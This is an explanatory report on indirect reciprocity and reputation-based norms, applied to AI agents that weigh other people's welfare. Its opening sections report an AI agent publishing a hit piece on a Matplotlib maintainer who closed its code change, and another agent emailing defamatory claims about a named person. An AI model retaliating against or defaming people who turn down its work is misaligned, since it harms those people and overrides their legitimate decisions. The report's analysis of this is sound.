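# Indirect Reciprocity: Helping Strangers According to Their Reputation, and What Follows if AI Agents Do It

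## Reputation, reciprocity and considerate agents

Indirect reciprocity means helping people who have a record of helping others and refusing to help those who don't. Biologists and game theorists study it because it may explain why people help strangers who will never be able to return the favor. Someone else who sees or hears about the help may treat the helper well later. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* points out that much of internet commerce works this way, since buyers look at a seller's reputation before they pay. AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, now deal with strangers too and can look them up before answering.

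Online information about someone's reputation may be unreliable. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article attacking his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where readers had followed a link to the agent's article and not to his own account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations he had never written, took its article down, and admitted that AI had fabricated them. It is unclear how far the agent acted alone, though its attack was online either way. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on his blog, thought the agent autonomous enough to have written its reply itself. 404 Media's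 *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers more cautiously to an "alleged AI agent", and Shambaugh allows that a person may have told it to retaliate.

Suppose a different agent handles a software company's inbox, and Shambaugh writes in to ask for an hour of free technical help. The agent has never dealt with him, so it searches for his name and finds the attack. Shambaugh himself wondered what another agent searching the internet would make of the piece. The agent can give him the hour or send a stock answer. Its choice depends on how it forms an opinion of someone from a story about him, and on how much that opinion changes the way it treats him.

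### The donation game

Game theorists model requests like this one as a donation game, in which a donor meets a recipient once. The donor can help, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor. If the donor refuses, nothing changes for either of them. Theorists call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". Suppose c = 1 and b = 5, so the hour costs the company 1 and is worth 5 to Shambaugh. A donor who helps ends the meeting at −1 and a donor who refuses ends it at 0, so the donor does better by refusing.

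The same thing happens when two people can each help the other. Ann's payoff from a single meeting with Ben, using the general formulas in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, comes out like this:

| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | 4 | −1 |
| Ann refuses | 5 | 0 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann is better off by 1 if she refuses. Ben can reason the same way, and if both refuse, each gets 0 instead of 4. In a town of a hundred people who are each donor once and recipient once, the total gain is 400 if everyone helps and 0 if everyone refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe most research on cooperation as work on mechanisms that shift people's interests so that cooperation can last.

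### Helping those who helped me, and those who helped others

The best-known mechanism is direct reciprocity, in which I help those who helped me. It needs repeat meetings. Suppose that after every round Ann and Ben meet again with probability δ, and that both play tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and afterwards copying the partner's last move. They each earn 4 a round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If Ann always refuses, she gets 5 once and nothing after that. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat therefore beats constant refusal when 4/(1 − δ) > 5, which means δ > 0.2, or in general δ > c/b. However, García and Traulsen note that constant refusal is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a population that starts there can stay there.

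With strangers, δ is close to zero, so the argument fails. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* lists limited memory, misread behaviour and the number of possible partners as further problems in large groups. An AI agent with good records could overcome the memory problem, but most people who write to it once will still never write again, and it will still have no history with newcomers.

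Indirect reciprocity (I help those who helped others) doesn't require the same two people to meet twice. Ann helps Ben, and Carla, who knows about it, later helps Ann. Ann's return depends on what Carla knows, and Ben doesn't need to be there. This lets indirect reciprocity extend to strangers, which direct reciprocity can't do, but it also makes it depend heavily on information about third parties. People do seem to exchange a lot of this information. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* cites work suggesting that two thirds of human conversation is about social topics.

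### From an act to a reputation and back

Models of indirect reciprocity follow a loop. Someone acts, and observers judge the act and store the judgement or pass it on. The next person to meet the actor behaves accordingly, which gives observers a new act to judge. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, stress that the same individual is a player on one occasion and an observer on another, so missing information can cause harm in either role.

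Shambaugh's case has completed most of this cycle. He refused a request, the agent judged the refusal "gatekeeping" and published its judgement, and any agent that now receives a message from him is the next donor. Agents can also spread such judgements through other channels. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent emailed defamatory claims about a named person to its full mailing list.

A social norm consists of two rules. The assessment rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation based on the donor's act, and the action rule determines whether the donor helps, given the reputations involved. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) writes the action rule as S(X, Y), where X is the donor's reputation and Y the recipient's, and the assessment rule as R(X, Y, A), where A is the donor's act. With two possible reputations and two possible acts,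 R has to cover eight situations and S four, so there are 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 possible norms if both rules are deterministic. The simplest interesting action rule is that of the discriminator, who helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one.

The assessment rule affects Shambaugh's reputation. He refused because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, and because he had written up that task so that beginners could learn on it. Observers who count every refusal as bad will still think worse of him, but those who also consider whom he refused may not.

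It also matters who holds the opinions. Under public assessment, everyone shares one opinion of each person. Under private assessment, each observer forms their own. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, record private opinions in a grid, with a 1 where person i thinks well of person j and a 0 where i thinks badly of j. For a hundred people the grid has 10,000 entries, and under public assessment all hundred rows are identical. Under private assessment, the rows start to differ as soon as one observer misses or misreads an act. The difference can then grow, because observers who disagree about one person will also disagree about anyone who helps that person. A rating site that shows every visitor the same score is close to public assessment, while a hundred agents that each keep notes from their own searches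 are closer to private assessment.

Models usually allow for two kinds of error. An execution error, with probability ε, occurs when a donor means to help and the help fails to happen; think of an agent whose useful reply never leaves the outbox. Observers may then correctly record a refusal that the donor never intended. An assessment error, with probability μ, occurs when an observer records the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If R is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the chance that the donor comes out good is

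$$\tilde{R} = (1 - 2\mu)\,R + \mu ,$$

which gives 1 − μ for an act that deserves a good mark and μ for one that deserves a bad mark. At μ = 0.5 the judgement is a coin toss. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, keep a further slip apart, in which the observer mistakes help for refusal or the reverse, but they find that it plays much the same part as an assessment error as long as nearly everyone is in good standing. All of these are honest accidents. A text written to damage somebody is a different thing, and a model with a small random μ will probably understate what it can do.

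### Agents whose objective includes other people

So far the donor has been self-interested, and reputation has supplied the motive to help. An AI agent need not be self-interested. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which its designer defines. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent weigh its own expected reward against another agent's, which it estimated by imagining that the two had swapped positions. This method works only if the two agents share at least some goals.

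Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did without that assumption. Their agent starts from a set of guesses about what each other party values, with a probability for each guess. It collects its own reward r₁ at every step, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, it also receives

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s') .$$

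V is how well person i can expect to do from s′ onwards if guess j about that person is right, P is the probability of the guess, and γ discounts the future. αᵢ is the "caring coefficient" for person i. A related version rewards the agent for leaving other people able to begin their own tasks. This protects their ability to reach their goals without the agent having to estimate how much they would enjoy it.

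They tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that opens with a single key. The agents act at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine. The considerate agent receives a share of the other's reward as it goes, set by a coefficient. With a coefficient of zero, it leaves with the key and the other agent scores −123. With any coefficient between about 0.011 and 1, it puts the key back on its way out, losing one point and raising the other's score by 90, to −33. The lower threshold is 1/90, the ratio of that loss to that gain. Above 1, it waits and lets the other agent go first. It loses eight points and the other gains eight, so the total no longer improves.

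These are toy worlds, and Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how an agent would acquire a realistic set of guesses about what people value. The more recent *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) looks at considerate behaviour in agents as it occurs. It codes 120 runs in which difficulties pile up, and reports that attention to others became more common as the runs went on. The coding records whether such behaviour appeared but not whether it was appropriate, so it can't show that anyone was better off.

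### Letting the weight depend on reputation

Considerateness, then, is the weight that an agent gives, in choosing its actions, to their effects on other people. Setting the agent's weight on itself to 1 and leaving out the details of timing, the objective is

$$\text{own reward} \;+\; \sum_i w(\rho_i)\, U_i ,$$

where Uᵢ is the welfare of person i, ρᵢ is that person's reputation as the agent has it, and w is the weight. If w is constant, the agent's care is unconditional. If w rises and falls with ρ, the care is conditioned on reputation. Alamdari and colleagues chose their coefficients by hand and did not tie them to anyone's record, but the formula has room for it.

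Put this agent in the donation game. Helping changes its objective by −c + wb, so it helps whenever w > c/b, which is 0.2 at our prices. Give everyone a weight of 0.5 and it helps everyone. Give people in good standing 0.5 and people in bad standing 0.1, and it behaves exactly like a discriminator, though no rule about refusing bad people appears anywhere in its design. (The figures assume a common scale for welfare. Alamdari and colleagues warn that different parties may gain rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this.)

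A designer might want w to vary because, in game theory, unconditional helpers can be exploited. García and Traulsen describe simulations of the repeated game in which reciprocators and unconditional helpers do equally well together, so the share of unconditional helpers can drift upwards by chance until refusers spread by exploiting them. An AI agent's weights don't have to evolve like that, since a designer can hold them fixed. But an agent that helps everybody equally gives the people around it no extra reason to help one another, which could matter if such agents came to supply a large share of the help people receive.

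Unequal weights can also be based on need rather than merit. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests larger coefficients for people who would otherwise do worse. Weighting by reputation depends on a person's record, or on what somebody has written about it. This is the kind of weighting that raises the worry about social scoring, in which a rating makes people fare worse in unrelated settings or to a disproportionate degree.

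### Refusing help and doing harm

In the classic models of the donation game, the worst a donor can do is refuse to help, which leaves the recipient no worse off than before. Some later models also let donors harm recipients. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) lets a donor punish by giving up α to take β away from the recipient. Without punishment, stable cooperative norms exist as long as (1 − 2μ)b > c. With c = 1 and b = 5, this means they exist when the assessment error rate μ is below 0.4. If donors punish bad recipients instead of refusing them, with α = 1 and β = 5, the limit rises to 0.45 because recipients now lose more by having a bad reputation. But donors also punish people who got a bad reputation by mistake. At μ = 0.05, the best stable norm yields an average payoff of 3.8 per meeting with refusal and 3.5 with punishment.

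The weight w that a considerate agent gives a person affects both how much it helps them and how readily it harms them. Suppose an action benefits the agent by g and harms somebody else by h. The agent takes it whenever g > wh, so lowering w for a person with a bad reputation makes the agent readier to hurt them as well as slower to help. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, Alice's flowers lie on the shortest path out of a garden, and she loses 20 if someone walks through them. With a weight of 10 on Alice, the agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces another walker, Bob, to take a longer way round. With a weight of 1, it just avoids the flowers. With a weight of 0, it tramples them to save a few steps. An agent that cut Alice's weight to 0 because of something it read would therefore trample her flowers as well as stop protecting them from others.

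Another formula from Alamdari and colleagues could separate avoiding harm from giving help. It replaces each value V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off than it found them but gains nothing for leaving them better off. A designer could give this term the same weight for everybody and let reputation affect only a separate term for help. The separation would be somewhat imperfect, since they concede that an agent with this objective may still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

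## Image scoring: judging people by whether they helped

Image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. An observer who uses it lowers Shambaugh's score for closing the agent's code change, without needing to know anything about the agent or Matplotlib's policy. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) built their model of indirect reciprocity on this rule, and much of the later theory tries to fix its flaws.

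### How scores rise and fall

In their simulations, everyone starts life with a score of 0. The computer repeatedly draws two people at random and makes one of them the donor. A donor who helps gains a point, and a donor who refuses loses one. The recipient's score doesn't change. Everyone knows everyone else's score. A strategy is a whole number k, and a person with strategy k helps any recipient whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so someone with k = −5 helps everybody and someone with k = 6 helps nobody. Someone with k = 0 helps anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused, including newcomers.

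One run began with a random mix of strategies among 100 people, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and 125 meetings per generation. Each person took part in 2.5 meetings on average, so the same two people almost never met twice and direct reciprocity could play no part. At the end of each generation, people left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's strategy. After 150 generations nearly everyone had k = 0, the most demanding strategy that still helps newcomers, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

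When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand take up a random strategy, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Discriminators drove out refusers, and then the share of unconditional helpers drifted upwards, which allowed refusers to return, much as in the repeated game. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a smaller version by hand, with only good and bad scores and two rounds, in each of which everyone is a donor once and a recipient once. With b = 5 and c = 1 again, what happens when refusers enter a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers depends on the share of discriminators. If it is above 40%, the refusers die out at once. Between 25% and 40%, refusers spread for a while, but discriminators then gain on the unconditional helpers and the refusers disappear. Below 25%, the refusers take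 over. Frequent attempts by refusers therefore protect cooperation, because each failed attempt pushes the share of discriminators back up. Refusers win only if they stay away long enough for that share to drift below 25%.

In reality, few people know everyone's score. In another version of the model, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act. Over a long run, strategies with k of 0 or less made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten onlookers are half of the smallest group but a tenth of the largest, so a donor in the largest group is much less likely to know anything about the recipient.

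### Why observability has to exceed c/b

To see how much donors need to know, suppose there are only two scores. A person is good if they helped the last time they were a donor and bad if they refused. Everyone is a discriminator. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability q and treats unknown recipients as good. Ann and the recipient she meets are both good, and she considers refusing just this once.

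Refusing saves her c. It also leaves her with a bad reputation until she is next a donor, when she can help someone and recover. In this version of the model each person is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, so in a long game Ann will on average be a recipient once before her next turn as donor. The donor she meets knows about her refusal with probability q, and in that case she loses b. Her expected loss is qb, so she does better to help if

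$$qb > c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c}{b} .$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, Ann does better by helping only if q is above 0.2. At q = 0.5, refusing saves her 1 now but loses her 2.5 later. At q = 0.1, it saves her 1 and loses her only 0.5, so she does better by refusing.

If the game may end before Ann needs help, the condition for helping to benefit her is stricter. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one. She can then expect to be a recipient w/(2 − w) times before she is next a donor, instead of once, so helping benefits her if qb · w/(2 − w) > c. Nowak and Sigmund state the same condition in terms of the average number of rounds, which must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With our values of b and c, the average must exceed 1.5 rounds if everyone knows everything (q = 1) and 9 rounds if q is 0.25, while no number of rounds is enough if q is 0.2.

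They compare q > c/b to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b. Here the chance of knowing someone's record takes the place of relatedness. But the condition only ensures that refusers can't spread in a population of discriminators. It doesn't explain how discriminators become common. In a long game, refusers win unless discriminators make up more than c/(qb) of the population. With our values of b and c, that threshold is 20% even when everyone's record is known.

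Treating strangers as good is part of the successful strategy. Helping a stranger costs c but earns the helper a good mark, which brings a benefit of b from the next discriminator. Nowak and Sigmund call this first act of help "an entrance fee to the club of G-players", where G stands for good. They let discriminators differ in how readily they trust someone they know nothing about, and found that the more trusting ones spread whenever discriminators make up more than c/b of the population.

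Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the counterpart for agents that learn from their own rewards. Each agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from helping and from refusing, for every combination of its own reputation and the recipient's, and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. A reward that comes one meeting later counts for only γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. The help that a refuser loses does come one meeting later, so the condition becomes

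$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b} .$$

At q = 0.5 and our values of b and c, an agent will learn to refuse if γ, the weight it gives to the next meeting, is below 0.4, however good the records are in other respects. In simulations with 100 agents, b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, agents that began by refusing everyone learned to help recipients in good standing.

However, Geng and colleagues made these agents refuse every recipient in bad standing and let them learn only how to treat those in good standing. The agents therefore did not have to learn to refuse bad recipients, which is the harder of a discriminator's two tasks.

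### Why it pays to help bad people too

Suppose Ann now meets Ben, who is in bad standing. Under image scoring she gets a good mark if she helps him and a bad mark if she refuses, just as she would with anybody else. Refusing Ben saves her 1 now but loses her 5q later, so she should help him if q is above 0.2 and help no one if q is below 0.2. Whatever the value of q, she doesn't gain by helping the good and refusing the bad. Likewise, a learning agent that is free to choose will learn to help everyone if γqb > c and no one if γqb < c.

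Nowak and Sigmund note that a discriminator's own score falls when they punish someone with a low score by refusing to help. This is a serious problem, because indirect reciprocity only works if somebody refuses to help bad people.

We can put a number on the temptation. Let z be the share of discriminators and g the share of people in good standing, with everyone's reputation known. An unconditional helper behaves differently from a discriminator only when the recipient is bad, which happens in 1 − g of meetings. On those occasions the unconditional helper pays c and gets a good mark instead of a bad one, and the good mark is worth b if the next donor is a discriminator. The unconditional helper's advantage is therefore

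$$(1 - g)(zb - c)$$

per round as donor. If nobody is bad, this is zero, which is why the two types drifted in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. If some people are always bad, it is positive whenever z > c/b. But z > c/b is also what it takes to keep refusers out. So as long as discriminators are numerous enough to do their job, they do worse than people who help everybody, and their share falls until refusers can return.

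Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, started from the puzzle that image-scoring strategies had won in earlier simulations, even though analysis showed that using them wouldn't be in an individual's interest. Those simulations had followed a small group with no gene flow from other groups.

I think most of the puzzle goes away because donors eventually had nobody to refuse. In the run that k = 0 won, donors never failed to help by accident. Once everyone had k = 0, everyone helped and no score fell below 0, so discriminating did donors no harm. Chance also has more influence in a group of 100 than in a large population with a steady flow of newcomers, so a strategy can win in the smaller group without being in anybody's interest.

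Whole-number scores reduce the problem. A person with a score of 3 can refuse three people in a row and still get help from everyone with k = 0. But that person can refuse good people as safely as bad ones. Nowak and Sigmund tested strategies that also depend on the donor's own score. With full information, donors using the most common strategy helped recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while their own score was below 1. Overall, donors helped in 55% of meetings.

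In a different set of strategies, donors with a low score could repair it by helping anybody, as they would want to do according to the argument about Ann and Ben. Cooperation rose to 70% with full information and 80% with partial information. But the most common strategy was now to refuse everybody, because refusers gained when donors were less selective. When donors considered only their own score, they helped in fewer than 0.1% of meetings.

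### How bad marks spread

Even if discriminators resist the temptation and keep refusing bad people, they will gradually lose their good standing through mistakes. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious. If the agent in the software company's inbox refuses Shambaugh because of his record, it gets a bad mark, and another agent that refuses the company because of that mark gets one too.

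To see how fast this goes, take public assessment and a population made up entirely of discriminators. Everyone is a donor once per round, and intended help fails with probability ε. A donor comes out good only if the recipient was good and the help got through, so the share of good people changes from g to

$$g' = (1 - \varepsilon)\, g .$$

At ε = 0.05, the share of people who are good falls by 5% a round. It halves in about 14 rounds, and after 45 rounds only one person in ten is still good. Nothing stops the decline, because a bad discriminator can recover only by meeting a good recipient, and there are fewer of those every round.

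Adding assessment errors to execution errors raises the good share a little, because some people are wrongly marked good. If observers record the wrong mark with probability μ = 0.05, the good share levels off at about 34%. Without execution errors, it still falls to one half for any μ above zero. Even 99.9% accuracy only slows the decline.

Unconditional helpers do more to keep up the share of people in good standing, because they earn good marks whoever they meet. Without errors, Nowak and Sigmund's formula for that share in the next round is x₁ + x₃g, where x₁ is the share of unconditional helpers, x₃ the share of discriminators and g the current share in good standing. If intended help fails with probability ε, the result is multiplied by 1 − ε. With 10% unconditional helpers, 90% discriminators and ε = 0.05, about 66% of people stay in good standing. Image scoring therefore needs some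 people who help everybody to maintain good reputations, but too many of them let refusers spread.

*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) added errors to the earlier analysis and found that indirect reciprocity can't then be based on image scoring. Cooperation was evolutionarily stable with a standing strategy, which also considers whom the donor refused. This means that a different strategy couldn't spread if a few people adopted it. The result depends on errors, but they occur in almost any real use of reputation. The argument about Ann and Ben assumes even less, only that one bad person turns up for whatever reason.

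### Forgiving just enough

There is a version of scoring that survives both problems. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, call it generous scoring. A person who helps always gets a good mark. A person who refuses gets a good mark anyway with some probability, which I'll write as φ. In their model two people meet and each decides whether to help the other, and every player keeps a private opinion of everyone else. They show that exactly one value of φ keeps full cooperation in equilibrium when players rely on third-party information:

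$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{1 + (n-2)\,\delta}{1 + (n-2)(1-2e)} \cdot \frac{c}{\delta b} ,$$

where n is the size of the population, δ the probability that the same two people will meet again, and e the probability that an onlooker mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. In a large population this is close to 1 − c/((1 − 2e)b). At our prices and with no mistakes, φ is 0.8.

The value 0.8 makes Ann exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, whether the recipient is good or bad. Refusing saves her 1, but it gives her a bad mark with probability 0.2, and a bad mark lowers her payoff by 5, so her expected loss is also 1. This removes the temptation to help Ben, because refusing him doesn't reduce her expected payoff. Schmid and colleagues prove that no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, however complicated it is and however much information it uses. Ordinary equilibrium results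 in this field cover only a limited list of alternatives.

Forgiveness also stops bad reputations from spreading. In the calculation with public assessment and ε = 0.05, setting φ = 0.8 makes the share of people with good reputations settle at about 99% instead of falling towards zero.

In this equilibrium, however, refusers earn as much as helpers. Someone who never helps gets a good mark 80% of the time and earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 a round, and a helper earns 5 − 1 = 4. Since refusing brings neither a gain nor a loss, the equilibrium does nothing to push refusers out. It also requires an exact level of forgiveness. If people forgive slightly less, helping everyone is again the best strategy, and if they forgive slightly more, refusing everyone is. Schmid and colleagues reply that nobody has to calculate φ, since in their simulations players came close to such strategies by trying things out and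 copying those who did better.

In those simulations, cooperation through third-party information evolved when the same two people met only occasionally, reports were reliable and new strategies were rare. It declined quickly once more than about one new strategy appeared per generation. Accuracy matters more for starting cooperation than for sustaining it. With the payoffs used in this report, scoring can sustain cooperation with fewer repeat meetings than direct reciprocity needs, as long as onlookers misread fewer than 40% of acts.

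### Not having to look up the recipient

Generous scoring keeps image scoring's one clear advantage, that an observer never needs to know the recipient's reputation. If a rule takes account of whom Ann refused, an observer judging her for refusing Ben needs to know Ben's reputation, which depends on whom Ben refused, and so on. Under image scoring the observer only needs to know what Ann did. A mistake about Ben can still lead Ann to refuse him, but it can't change how observers judge the refusal. Two observers who saw it will agree about her even if they disagree about him, which is useful under private assessment. The rule may also be closer to what people do, since Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which many participants seemed to judge others by their acts alone.

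Sasaki and colleagues' own repair, a rule called Staying, gives up part of this advantage. It scores a donor in the usual way if the recipient is good. If the recipient is bad, the observer makes no judgement and the donor's reputation stays the same. So if Ben is bad, Ann does better by refusing him, because she keeps the 1 she would have given up by helping and her reputation doesn't change.

Staying has a large advantage over image scoring when discriminators are rare. With public assessment, long games and both kinds of error at 5%, discriminators need to make up about 23% of the population to displace refusers under image scoring, and about 1.5% under Staying. The threshold is lower because a good discriminator surrounded by refusers keeps its good reputation and can still recognize the few others like it. But Staying requires the observer to find out whether Ben was bad before deciding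 whether to judge Ann at all.

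## Standing and stern judging: taking into account who was refused

An observer who finds out that Ben was in bad standing can count Ann's refusal to help him as justified and mark her good, rather than just decline to judge her. The idea is older than image scoring. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, credit it to Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, which proposed a norm that theorists call standing. Under standing, a good person becomes bad by refusing another good person but stays good after refusing a bad one. In 1992 Kandori published a norm for enforcing cooperation across a whole community. Its details depended on the ratio of b to c, and Pacheco and colleagues say that it amounts to stern judging if those details are held fixed.

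Standing also takes the donor's own reputation into account. Simple standing and stern judging leave it out, so an observer needs to know only what the donor did and whether the recipient was good or bad. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, compare these two rules with image scoring and with shunning, the harshest of the four. The rules agree about good recipients and differ only in the last two rows:

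| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad person is judged good whether they help or refuse, while under shunning they are judged bad either way. Under stern judging, only one act earns a good reputation in each meeting, and when the recipient is bad, that act is to refuse.

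None of the four rules takes into account why a donor refused. Shambaugh turned down an agent that had no record. If observers treat newcomers as good, they will judge him bad under every rule, and Matplotlib's policy of requiring a human in the loop makes no difference. Observers who already thought the agent was bad would judge Shambaugh good under simple standing or stern judging, but not under the other two.

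### One failed act of help

Suppose everyone starts out good and everyone shares the same opinion of each person. All are discriminators except Eve, who helps everybody. Ann means to help Ben, but the help never reaches him. Carla then meets Ann, Dan meets Carla, and Eve meets Ann, who hasn't yet had another turn as donor.

| Meeting | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
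| 1. Ann's help for Ben fails | Ann turns bad | Ann turns bad | Ann turns bad | Ann turns bad |
| 2. Carla refuses Ann | Carla turns bad | Carla stays good | Carla stays good | Carla turns bad |
| 3. Dan meets Carla | Dan refuses, turns bad | Dan helps, stays good | Dan helps, stays good | Dan refuses, turns bad |
| 4. Eve helps Ann | Eve stays good | Eve stays good | Eve turns bad | Eve turns bad |
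| Bad at the end | Ann, Carla, Dan | Ann | Ann, Eve | Ann, Carla, Dan, Eve |

Under image scoring and shunning, Carla loses her good reputation for doing what a discriminator should do, and Dan then loses his for refusing her. Both keep their good reputations under simple standing and stern judging. These two rules give different results only in the fourth meeting, because it is the only one in which somebody helps a bad person.

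How Ann can regain a good reputation also depends on the rule. If the next recipient she meets is good, she helps and becomes good again under all four rules. If the recipient is bad, she refuses, which makes her good again under simple standing and stern judging but leaves her bad under the other two.

### How many people stay good

The same reasoning gives the share of good people in a large population. Take stern judging with public assessment, a population made up entirely of discriminators, and execution errors only. Everyone is a donor once per round, and a share g of people are currently good. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g, tries to help, and comes out bad with probability ε because the help fails. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses and always comes out good. The only people who are bad in the next round are therefore those who failed to help a good recipient:

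$$g' = 1 - \varepsilon g .$$

The share stops changing when g′ = g, which gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon} .$$

At ε = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and about 90% of all meetings end in help. Under image scoring the same errors drove the share of good people towards zero. Simple standing gives the same result as stern judging here, because the two rules differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad person, and discriminators never do that.

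Reputations also recover very quickly. If a scandal left only 10% of people with a good reputation, 99.5% would have one after one more round. Almost every donor in that round would meet a recipient with a bad reputation and earn a good one by refusing to help, so hardly anyone would be helped until the round after.

Assessment errors matter less under standing and stern judging than under image scoring or shunning. With both kinds of error at 5%, the formula in Kessinger and colleagues gives a share of good people of 91%, compared with 34% under the other two rules.

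### Searching all 4,096 norms

Simple standing and stern judging are only two of many possible rules. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) searched all rules of this kind by pairing each of the 16 action rules with each of the 256 assessment rules. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and change partners after each meeting, and assessment is public.

A norm had to pass two tests. First, it had to lead nearly everyone to help nearly always when everybody followed it and errors were rare. Second, it had to be stable, meaning that a few people who switched to any other action rule would earn strictly less than the rest. The second test didn't need to cover people who switched to another assessment rule, because a few dissenters can't change an opinion that the whole population shares.

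Eight norms passed even when b was only slightly larger than c. They share these features:

- A good donor helps a good recipient and stays good. A good donor who refuses a good recipient turns bad.
- A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- A bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again. A bad donor who refuses a good recipient stays bad.

Image scoring and shunning both fail on the second point. That leaves three situations in which the assessment can go either way, and the 2 × 2 × 2 combinations are the leading eight:

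| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | good | good | bad |
| Consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | good |
| Fourth norm (unnamed) | good | bad | good |
| Fifth norm (unnamed) | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| Staying | good | bad | bad |
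| Judging | bad | bad | bad |

Bad donors help bad recipients under standing and consistent standing, where helping is the only way they can earn a good reputation from the meeting. They refuse under the other six norms.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) explains why good donors have to refuse bad recipients under any norm that passes both tests. If the norm works, almost everyone is good, so a bad person almost always meets good donors. If those donors helped, a bad reputation would do no harm to the person who had it, and nobody would have a reason to avoid one. The threat of refusal sustains helping, even though donors rarely need to carry it out.

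They also found sixteen more norms that pass when b is more than twice c. Under these, a bad donor refuses even good recipients and still regains a good reputation. The simplest is Forgiver, under which a donor turns bad only by refusing a good recipient while good, and becomes good again on the next turn as donor. The threshold is higher because Ann saves c twice if she refuses Ben, once by refusing him and again on her next turn as donor, when she is bad and so isn't expected to help. In between she loses b once on average, so she is better off helping only if b > 2c.

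### What keeps a norm stable

The search assumed that errors were very rare. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* drops that assumption and reduces stability under public assessment to one inequality. Let Δv be the long-run advantage of having a good reputation now instead of a bad one. Wherever the norm tells a donor with reputation X to help a recipient with reputation Y, stability requires

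$$\left[\tilde{R}(X, Y, \text{help}) - \tilde{R}(X, Y, \text{refuse})\right] \Delta v > c .$$

The bracket is the amount by which helping raises the donor's chance of a good mark. Where the donor should refuse under the norm, the left side must be smaller than c. The norm is stable if the required inequality holds for each of the four pairs of reputations.

Image scoring fails because its bracket is the same for good and bad recipients. Under simple standing, the bracket is zero when the recipient is bad, so helping costs the donor c and brings no benefit. Under stern judging, it is negative because helping a bad person also damages the donor's reputation. Shunning also satisfies the inequalities when errors are rare, although it leaves most people bad and most requests for help unanswered. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's first test is therefore needed to exclude norms like shunning.

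Under simple standing and stern judging, a bad reputation lasts until the next turn as donor and costs one act of help on average, so Δv = b. With errors, both norms are stable if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\varepsilon)(1-d)} ,$$

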